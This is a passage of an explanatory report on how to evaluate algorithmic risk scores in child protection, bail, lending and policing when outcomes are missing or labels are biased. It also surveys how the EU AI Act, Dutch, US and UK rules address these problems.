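The office would conclude that the model catches 80% of dangerous cases, when the true figure is 62%. This could happen if staff mostly investigate families with long records, which give the model more information.

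Without an assumption about the 600 uninvestigated families, the share of dangerous cases the model would have caught could be anywhere from 15% to 89%. It would be 89% if the 90 families it flagged were all in danger and the other 510 were safe, and 15% if the 90 were safe and the 510 were all in danger.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used these differences to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, a method they call contraction.

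Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. An analyst scores the lenient judge's 90 with the algorithm and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores. That leaves 70, the same number the strict judge released. If 8 of these 70 missed their court dates and 11 of the strict judge's 70 did, the algorithm did better than the strict judge. The analyst didn't have to guess any outcomes, because the judges had released every defendant in the comparison.

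This works even if judges act on unrecorded information, such as how a defendant behaves in court. But it can't test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's, and the result is imprecise if that judge heard few cases. An algorithm free to choose might also have released some of the ten people the lenient judge detained. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that such a comparison gives only one of the values compatible with the data.

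*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates what share of defendants would commit misconduct (missing court or getting arrested again) if a judge released everyone. Suppose 20% of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 70% of defendants, 22% under judges who release 80%, and 24% under judges who release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 26%, which is an estimate of the average risk among all defendants.

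With an average for each race, the researchers can compare defendants of equal risk. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants would commit misconduct if released, and a judge hears 100 of each. The judge releases 65 Black defendants and 75 white defendants, and 15 of those released in each group commit misconduct.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 30 | 25 |
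| Of these, released | 15 (50%) | 15 (60%) |
| Would not commit misconduct | 70 | 75 |
| Of these, released | 50 (71%) | 60 (80%) |

This judge treats Black defendants more harshly whether or not they would commit misconduct. New York City judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap came from different treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

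*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) later applied the method to risk scores. A conventional score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap came from inputs such as past felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants even at equal risk. For example, if Black defendants have an average of 0.5 more convictions at equal risk, and each conviction adds three points to the score, that input alone adds 1.5 points to the gap. The researchers subtracted such differences from every input before fitting the model. The resulting score had no gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower because they had also corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

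These results rely on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. If those judges detain only people who are almost certain to offend, misconduct would rise faster near 100% release than a straight line predicts. The 2022 finding held under several ways of extending the trend, but none of them can use data from a judge who released everyone.

The approach also needs something close to random assignment, which many public services lack. Call screeners in Allegheny County work different shifts, and the calls differ by time of day and day of the week, so a screener who investigates few families may be getting less serious calls.

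### Estimating risk under a fixed decision

Without random assignment, researchers often assume that the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. If so, two families with identical records differ only by chance in whether they got a visit, so the outcome for one can stand in for the missing outcome of the other.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, used this assumption to estimate $Y^0$, the outcome without an investigation. They argue that a screener deciding whether to investigate needs to know this risk. An ordinary model instead predicts outcomes under past decisions. If investigations prevented harm in a certain kind of family, such families look safe in the data, and the model gives the next one a low score.

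Their method begins with a model $\hat{s}_0(X)$ that predicts the outcome without an investigation from a family's records $X$. A second model, $\hat{\pi}(X)$, estimates the probability that staff would investigate. The average risk without investigations is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i) + \frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term is a prediction for every family. The second corrects the predictions using the families staff did not investigate, whose $Y^0$ is known. Suppose 100 families have identical records, staff investigate 75 of them, and the first model predicts that 40% would be the subject of another call if nobody investigated. The model predicts another call for 10 of the 25 uninvestigated families, but 12 have one. Because staff left one family in four uninvestigated, each counts for four, so the formula adds $2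 \times 4 = 8$ to the 40 families predicted, for an estimate of 48 in 100, or 48%. To measure accuracy, an analyst applies the same calculation to the families a model flags.

Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. The corrections average out to zero if the predictions are right, and they remove the errors in the predictions if the probabilities are right.

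Coston and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated cases in which the intervention cut the risk of a bad outcome from 40% to 4%. Ordinary evaluation scored a model trained on observed outcomes higher than one trained to predict $Y^0$, although the second model was better at predicting risk without the intervention. The doubly robust evaluation ranked the two models correctly.

The researchers then used more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County. The outcome was whether another call came within six months, which is known whether or not staff investigate. Ordinary evaluation again rated the ordinary model higher, while doubly robust evaluation rated the counterfactual model higher. The researchers also used both models to predict which investigated children would enter foster care. The counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62, while the ordinary model scored 0.48, slightly worse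 than guessing. If the county investigated the half of cases with the highest scores, it would screen out nearly half of the children who later entered care using the ordinary model, and 27% using the counterfactual model.

This check supports the conclusion, but foster care placement depends partly on staff judgement, so a model could do well by matching their judgement. The main assumption is also hard to defend fully. The data included the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger, but a caller's exact words or hesitation could affect the decision without being recorded.

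Treatment effects can also make a fair score look unfair. Black families in the data were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their observed risk. An accurate warning about a family could then count as a false alarm because the investigation had prevented the predicted outcome. The counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race under ordinary evaluation, but doubly robust evaluation showed that it was well calibrated for both groups. Coston and colleagues also found that correcting a model to equalise an ordinary fairness measure could widen the gap in the counterfactual version of that measure.

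A high risk without a visit doesn't mean that a visit would help. *Triage Score* (2026) therefore builds a score from the outcomes under both decisions, again assuming that the records capture whatever influenced staff. Even then, the rates of harm with and without visits don't determine how many children the visits protect. If 20% of children come to harm without visits and 10% with them, the visits might protect 10% and harm nobody, or protect 20% and harm another 10%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that choosing between such possibilities requires a further assumption, such as that the intervention never makes anyone worse off.

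### Cases on which experts agree

The doubly robust formula fails if staff always make the same decision about some kind of case. If they investigate every family of a certain kind, there are no outcomes from uninvestigated families of that kind to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common, because experts find some cases easy and never choose the option that would reveal the outcome.

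The final version of that work, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, treats such agreement as information. The researchers first train a model to predict what staff will decide, and find the cases where it predicts a decision with at least 95% confidence. They then check that the prediction doesn't depend on one or two people, by calculating how it would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. To train the final model, they use the staff decision as the label where many workers seem to agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere.

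They tested this on emergency-department records with 20 simulated staff, who knew that some patients needed priority even though they would not be admitted to hospital. Learning from both sources raised the AUC for true need from 0.80 to 0.86. The method still worked when all the simulated staff wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. But when they turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.60, because the method treated the shared prejudice as expertise.

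On 46,544 Allegheny referrals, the combined model was better than one trained only on foster-care placements at finding families who later received services or whose allegations investigators confirmed, and about as good at predicting placements. However, the researchers could compare the models only on referrals that staff had investigated. The test therefore shows little about whether staff were right to screen out the kinds of calls they consistently screened out, because the method has no outcomes to learn from for those calls.

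Doctors face an extreme version of this problem with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the others, experts' guesses about what would have happened. The guesses are imperfect, and a doctor who is too pessimistic at the bedside may be just as pessimistic when reviewing the file.

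### Ranges instead of single answers

An evaluator who doubts that the records are complete can report a range. Rambachan and colleagues write the true risk for people with records $x$ as

$$\mu^*(x) = \mu_1(x) + \pi_0(x)\,\delta(x)$$

Here $\mu_1(x)$ is the risk among cases with known outcomes, and $\pi_0(x)$ is the share of cases whose outcomes are missing. The unknown $\delta(x)$ is the difference in risk between the two groups. Setting it to zero means assuming that the records are complete. The researchers instead choose limits for $\delta(x)$ and calculate the best and worst accuracy that those limits allow.

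In the example of 1,000 referrals, investigators found danger in 60% of the investigated families with flags and 10% of those without. If the uninvestigated families had the same rates, the model would catch 67% of all dangerous cases, which is closer to the true 62% than the original 80% but still too high. Suppose the evaluator assumes only that, with or without flags, uninvestigated families have between a quarter of the investigated families' rate and the full rate. The model would then catch between 59% and 80% of dangerous cases. This range is much narrower than 15% to 89% and still includes the true 62%.

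Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 loan applications at an Australian bank. About a third had led to a loan, so the bank didn't know whether the other applicants would have defaulted. If those applicants were no riskier than similar borrowers, a credit score's AUC was 0.637. If they were up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

The score also had a 24% larger error for borrowers with below-median incomes. That gap could disappear across all applicants only if people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. A lending expert can judge whether that ratio is plausible more easily than whether the records are complete. The gap also depended on the accuracy measure, since the AUC hardly differed between the income groups even before the researchers allowed for missing information.

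Newer work extends these ranges to other questions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* estimates the best combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm could achieve. The method gives a range if decision-makers used unrecorded information. It gives a single answer only if the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing and every kind of case had some chance of selection. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, then ranks groups of cases by how much learning their outcomes would narrow the range per unit of cost. An agency that can afford only a few audits could use such a ranking to choose which groups to audit.

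All these calculations become harder once a model is in use, because its scores determine which outcomes the agency sees next and may change how people behave. For example, a lender that approves only applicants above a cutoff gives people a reason to change whatever would raise their score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to learn only from accepted applicants in this situation, and studies how the recorded features of rejected applicants can help correct the estimates.

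### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even a perfect estimate of missing outcomes would cover only the kind of outcome the agency records. If a bail algorithm predicts re-arrest, these methods can estimate how many detained defendants police would have arrested again if they had been released, but not how many would have committed a crime.

The best-known example comes from American health care, where no outcomes were missing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that chose patients with complex needs for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, so the software gave them lower scores. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same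 score. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to combine predicted cost with predicted health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%.

Checking the accuracy of the cost predictions would not have revealed this error. The researchers found it because they also had patients' diagnoses and test results, which measured need more directly. Police forces rarely have a similarly direct measure of offending.

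*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that, contrary to common belief, adding inputs can make a risk score worse when its label is a flawed proxy, such as arrest for criminal behaviour. For example, adding a person's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest but also build into the score local differences in arrest rates, such as the one between Memphis and Nashville.

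### Sensitivity analysis for biased labels

When no better label exists, an evaluator can still ask how wrong the existing one would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for risk scores in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assume that some people with no new arrest did reoffend, vary the assumed number in each group, and recalculate the error rates.

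Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 400 | 300 |
| Not arrested again | 600 | 700 |
| Not arrested again but rated high risk | 240 | 210 |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 40% | 30% |

The tool seems to raise more false alarms in Group A, but the gap would disappear if 86 of the 240 people counted as false alarms in that group had reoffended without getting caught. The group's false-positive rate would then be $(240-86)/(600-86)$, or 30%. If the 86 hidden reoffenders were instead among the people rated low risk, the rate would be $240/514$, or 47%, and the gap would be wider.

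With 86 hidden reoffenders, police would have missed 18% of the people in Group A who reoffended. That share is modest, given that police in 16 states made no arrest in about half of the simple assaults they recorded. Assuming that the tool rated all 86 high risk and that Group B had no hidden reoffenders is extreme, but the example shows how a small error in the labels can matter. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell also concluded that even small biases in the labels can call a fairness finding into question.

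Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) combined the two problems in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. Their method corrects for wrong labels and for the effects of past decisions together. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the recorded outcome under decision $t$, for people with the same records. If the proxy wrongly records a bad outcome for a share $\alpha_t$ of the people who had a good one, and misses a share $\beta_t$ of the truly bad outcomes, the true probability is

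$$p_t = \frac{q_t - \alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}$$

Suppose someone calls again about 20% of a group of families that nobody investigated. If 2% of safe families are reported again and 40% of dangerous ones are not, the true share in danger is $(0.20-0.02)/(1-0.02-0.40)$, or 31%. If calls miss only 20% of dangerous families, the share is 23%. The error rates carry a subscript because they can depend on the decision. After an investigation, for example, a teacher may watch a child more closely and report problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

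According to Rambachan and colleagues, this method also requires records of everything that affected both the past decisions and the outcomes. The analyst must know the two error rates or estimate them from cases whose true risk is known. Estimating them for the families in this example would mean investigating a random sample of those the office had screened out and counting how many of the children in danger no one had called about again.

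## What laws and oversight bodies require

The main AI rules in the European Union, the United States and the UK don't require an agency to investigate any cases at random, so an agency that wants to know how many dangerous cases it screens out has to check voluntarily. The table shows how far each set of rules requires three checks that matter for software trained on recorded incidents.

| Rule | Comparison with an independent measure | Evaluation of the effect on decisions | Monitoring for feedback |
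|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Impact assessment before first use | Yes, if the system keeps learning |
| EU AI Act, crime maps | No | No | No |
| Dutch SyRI ruling (2020) | No | No | No |
| US federal guidance (2025) | No | Testing and an impact assessment before use | General monitoring only |
| Santa Cruz ban (2020) | No | No | No |
| UK equality law and police guidance | No, but forces must check for bias | Advice only | No |

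### The EU ban on predicting who will offend

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, and does not regulate most of the rest. Article 5(1)(d) bans software that assesses a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. The ban has applied to both companies that sell such software and police forces that use it since February 2025.

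The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a banned tool that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban would probably also cover a tool that rates children as risky because a sibling or friend has a high score. But police may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A system can also fall outside the ban if it uses other information that is "real, substantial and meaningful".

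It is unclear how this would apply to a list like Chicago's, which scored people mainly on their arrest records. Police could argue that an arrest is a verifiable fact. The European Commission accepts that argument for tools that predict whether convicted prisoners will reoffend, and treats those tools as high-risk but legal. The argument is weaker for someone whom police arrested three years ago and released without charge.

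The ban doesn't cover predictions about places. The Commission's example is software that scores areas of a city by their past crime rates so that police can decide where to patrol, which is what PredPol did. The Commission reasons that such scores don't assess any particular person. If police then add an area's score to a profile of someone who lives there, the system counts as person-based and the ban can apply. The ban would not apply to an officer who stops a man because he is standing in a flagged area, since the officer has not used AI to profile him.

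In its guidelines, the Commission warns that historical crime data can reinforce bias, and it cites a report by the EU's rights agency that simulated runaway feedback in patrols.

Place-based systems also seem to escape the rules for high-risk AI. The examples accompanying the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) put forecasts of where and when burglaries are likely outside the high-risk category, as long as they don't profile individuals. The draft isn't binding, but it follows the wording of the Act, whose entries on predicting crime refer to the risks of a "natural person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that a system that falls short of the ban's conditions will still be classed as high-risk, which is right for many tools that score people but not for crime maps.

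The ban on predicting offences does not cover administrative offences, so it does not apply to a tool that looks for ordinary irregularities in tax returns. A separate ban on social scoring could stop a welfare agency from using unrelated facts, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse, to predict fraud. The agency may still use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. This ban restricts the inputs to a model like Rotterdam's, but it would not have corrected how the city chose its training cases.

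### Article 10 on data and Article 15 on feedback

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine where their data came from, state what they assume the data measure, and look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

These duties only partly address the problem of proxy labels. Suppose a company trains a reoffending score on every arrest in a city and records its assumption that arrests represent offences. A strict regulator could ask for evidence of that, and might reject the data if arrest rates differed as much as they do between Memphis and Nashville, while a lenient one could accept a complete set of arrests as complete data. Article 10 doesn't require the test data to come from a different source than the training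 data, so a system could pass with only circular validation.

Article 15 has the same weakness. Developers must declare how accurate their system is and which measure they used, but they can choose the records they test it against. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually fill this gap.

The feedback duty in the fourth paragraph of Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". One such measure would be giving less weight to incidents that officers discovered in heavily patrolled areas.

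PredPol's software kept learning, re-estimating its formula every night, but it made crime maps, so this duty would not apply to it. The duty does cover systems that score individuals, but their models often stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Rotterdam trained its model partly on people whom earlier versions had selected, so a feedback loop could run from one version to the next even though no version learned while in use. A court might not count that as continuing to learn. Article 10 narrows the gap by requiring developers to check for bias, particularly in data where outputs influence later inputs.

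Public bodies that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, identifying who is likely to be affected and what harm could follow. An agency can complete this forecast without comparing the decisions its staff make with the software to those they make without it. Police forces register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, which will make outside checks difficult.

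### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and delayed many of these duties. Most of the rules for high-risk systems used in policing and public services now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Systems already in use by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A welfare agency that starts using a model in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before Articles 10 and 15 apply.

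Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A standard on data or accuracy could still require an independent measure where one exists.

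The amendment also made it easier to test for bias. A new Article 4a lets the users of high-risk systems, and the developers and users of other systems, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The European Union cites the risk of bias when a system's outputs influence its later inputs as a particular reason to allow this. A police force could use the article to check a crime map that the rest of the Act does not cover, but the article expressly creates no obligation to check. It also requires the agency to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which could make it harder to track a feedback loop over several years.

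### The SyRI ruling

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records on tax, benefits, work, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

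The court objected mainly to secrecy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The government had also used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, so it could find fraud only there. The judges noted that this selective use created a risk of bias against poorer residents and people with a migration background.

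The ruling did not find SyRI's predictions wrong, forbid the state to link data to detect fraud, or set out how to test such a system. A government could meet most of the court's objections by publishing its model, limiting the data the model uses and adding safeguards, and still train it on a skewed sample of investigations. Publication would at least let outsiders find the problem, as they did in Rotterdam.

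### American guidance and city bans

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment that covers data quality. The agency must then monitor performance and adverse effects, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

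An agency could satisfy the testing rule with a randomised trial or a random audit, but it could also test against its own old cases. The memorandum doesn't mention feedback loops of this kind, although monitoring might detect one. The memorandum replaced guidance from 2024 that had separately told agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It covers only federal agencies, so a city police department or a county child-protection office doesn't have to follow it.

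Santa Cruz, California, one of the first places to use PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland followed within about a year. Both bans are broader than the EU's because they cover forecasts about places as well as people. Santa Cruz's council can lift its ban if it finds that a technology has support from peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. The first condition is weaker than it sounds, since a peer-reviewed journal published the Los Angeles trial even though it judged the software against police records.

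A ban does nothing about errors in the records, which commanders in Santa Cruz may still use to decide where officers patrol.

### The UK's position

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes the UK's approach as sector-led and mostly voluntary. The police chiefs' *AI Playbook for Policing* advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to make sure that evaluations capture racial disparities, but it gives little guidance on how to evaluate tools.

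Equality law requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty with its facial recognition software because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse. The same reasoning should apply to a predictive crime map. But a force can test facial recognition on photographs of people whose identities are known, whereas it may have only its own crime reports to test a map against.

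Police forces could do better for some crimes by also using other services' records. The same paper notes that combining police, hospital and ambulance data can identify stable hot spots of violence. Hospital records include injured people who never called the police, so they could show which neighbourhoods a police map misses.

### Evidence on compliance

There is little evidence that the new rules have changed anything yet. The Future of Privacy Forum found that authorities had not announced any enforcement of the AI Act's bans about a year after the bans took effect. Agencies may have dropped banned systems in advance, or nobody may have been checking. UK police forces rarely carry out or publish the evaluations that the playbook recommends.

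An official investigation found serious faults in OxRec, a tool that Dutch probation officers used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. The tool had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broken privacy law, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The justice ministry told the probation service to fix the tool or stop using it. About a year earlier, the European Commission had cited a validation study of OxRec as an example of the opportunities crime prediction offers. A published validation is evidence of how a tool performed when researchers tested it, but an agency may later run it with different data or settings.

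The best official tests covered Swedish parental benefit and American tax audits. Both used random checks that the agencies ran to measure how much money they were losing. American law on improper payments, which Congress wrote to control spending, therefore produces more independent evidence than the federal guidance on AI does. Police forces have no comparable duty to measure the crimes they miss, and the official reviews in Chicago and Los Angeles did not test the forecasts against a victim survey.

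### Arguments for banning and for regulating

Some supporters of a ban would object even to an accurate system, so better data would not satisfy them. The AI Act's preamble states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. Participants in the British workshop on police AI rejected individual risk scores for a similar reason, objecting more to the premise of predicting reoffending than to how police carried it out. The objection is strongest when scores lead to warnings, searches or detention, and weaker when they lead to an offer of help.

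Others, such as Amnesty International, support bans because of predictive policing's effects on racial profiling. Santa Cruz's police chief, Andy Mills, supported his city's ban, saying that predictive policing put officers in conflict with communities. This argument depends partly on what would replace the software. If officers would patrol the same streets without it, a ban changes less than its supporters hope, though it still stops police from presenting those patrols as the result of an objective calculation.

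The Commission argues for regulation because crime prediction can help forces with few resources work more efficiently and prevent offences. British police chiefs defend hot-spot patrols as a deterrent. The Pittsburgh trial supports patrolling hot spots but gives little reason to leave forecasting software unregulated. Critics cited in the British study argue that the AI Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to allow much of what the Act appears to restrict.

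In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written for the Council of Europe, the law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that AI is too varied for one set of rules. He recommends enforcing existing discrimination and data-protection law better and considering extra rules for each sector. He also points out that most discrimination law covers only characteristics such as skin colour, so it can miss unfair treatment of groups created by an algorithm. People who live where few victims report crime are such a group. In the Bogotá simulation, the district that lost the most patrols was one of the richest, and its residents would have had trouble bringing a discrimination claim.

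The evidence on testing favours separate rules for each sector, because tax agencies, child-protection offices and courts can run very different checks. A general law has to use words that fit all of them, such as "representative" and "appropriate", and leave regulators to decide what those words require.
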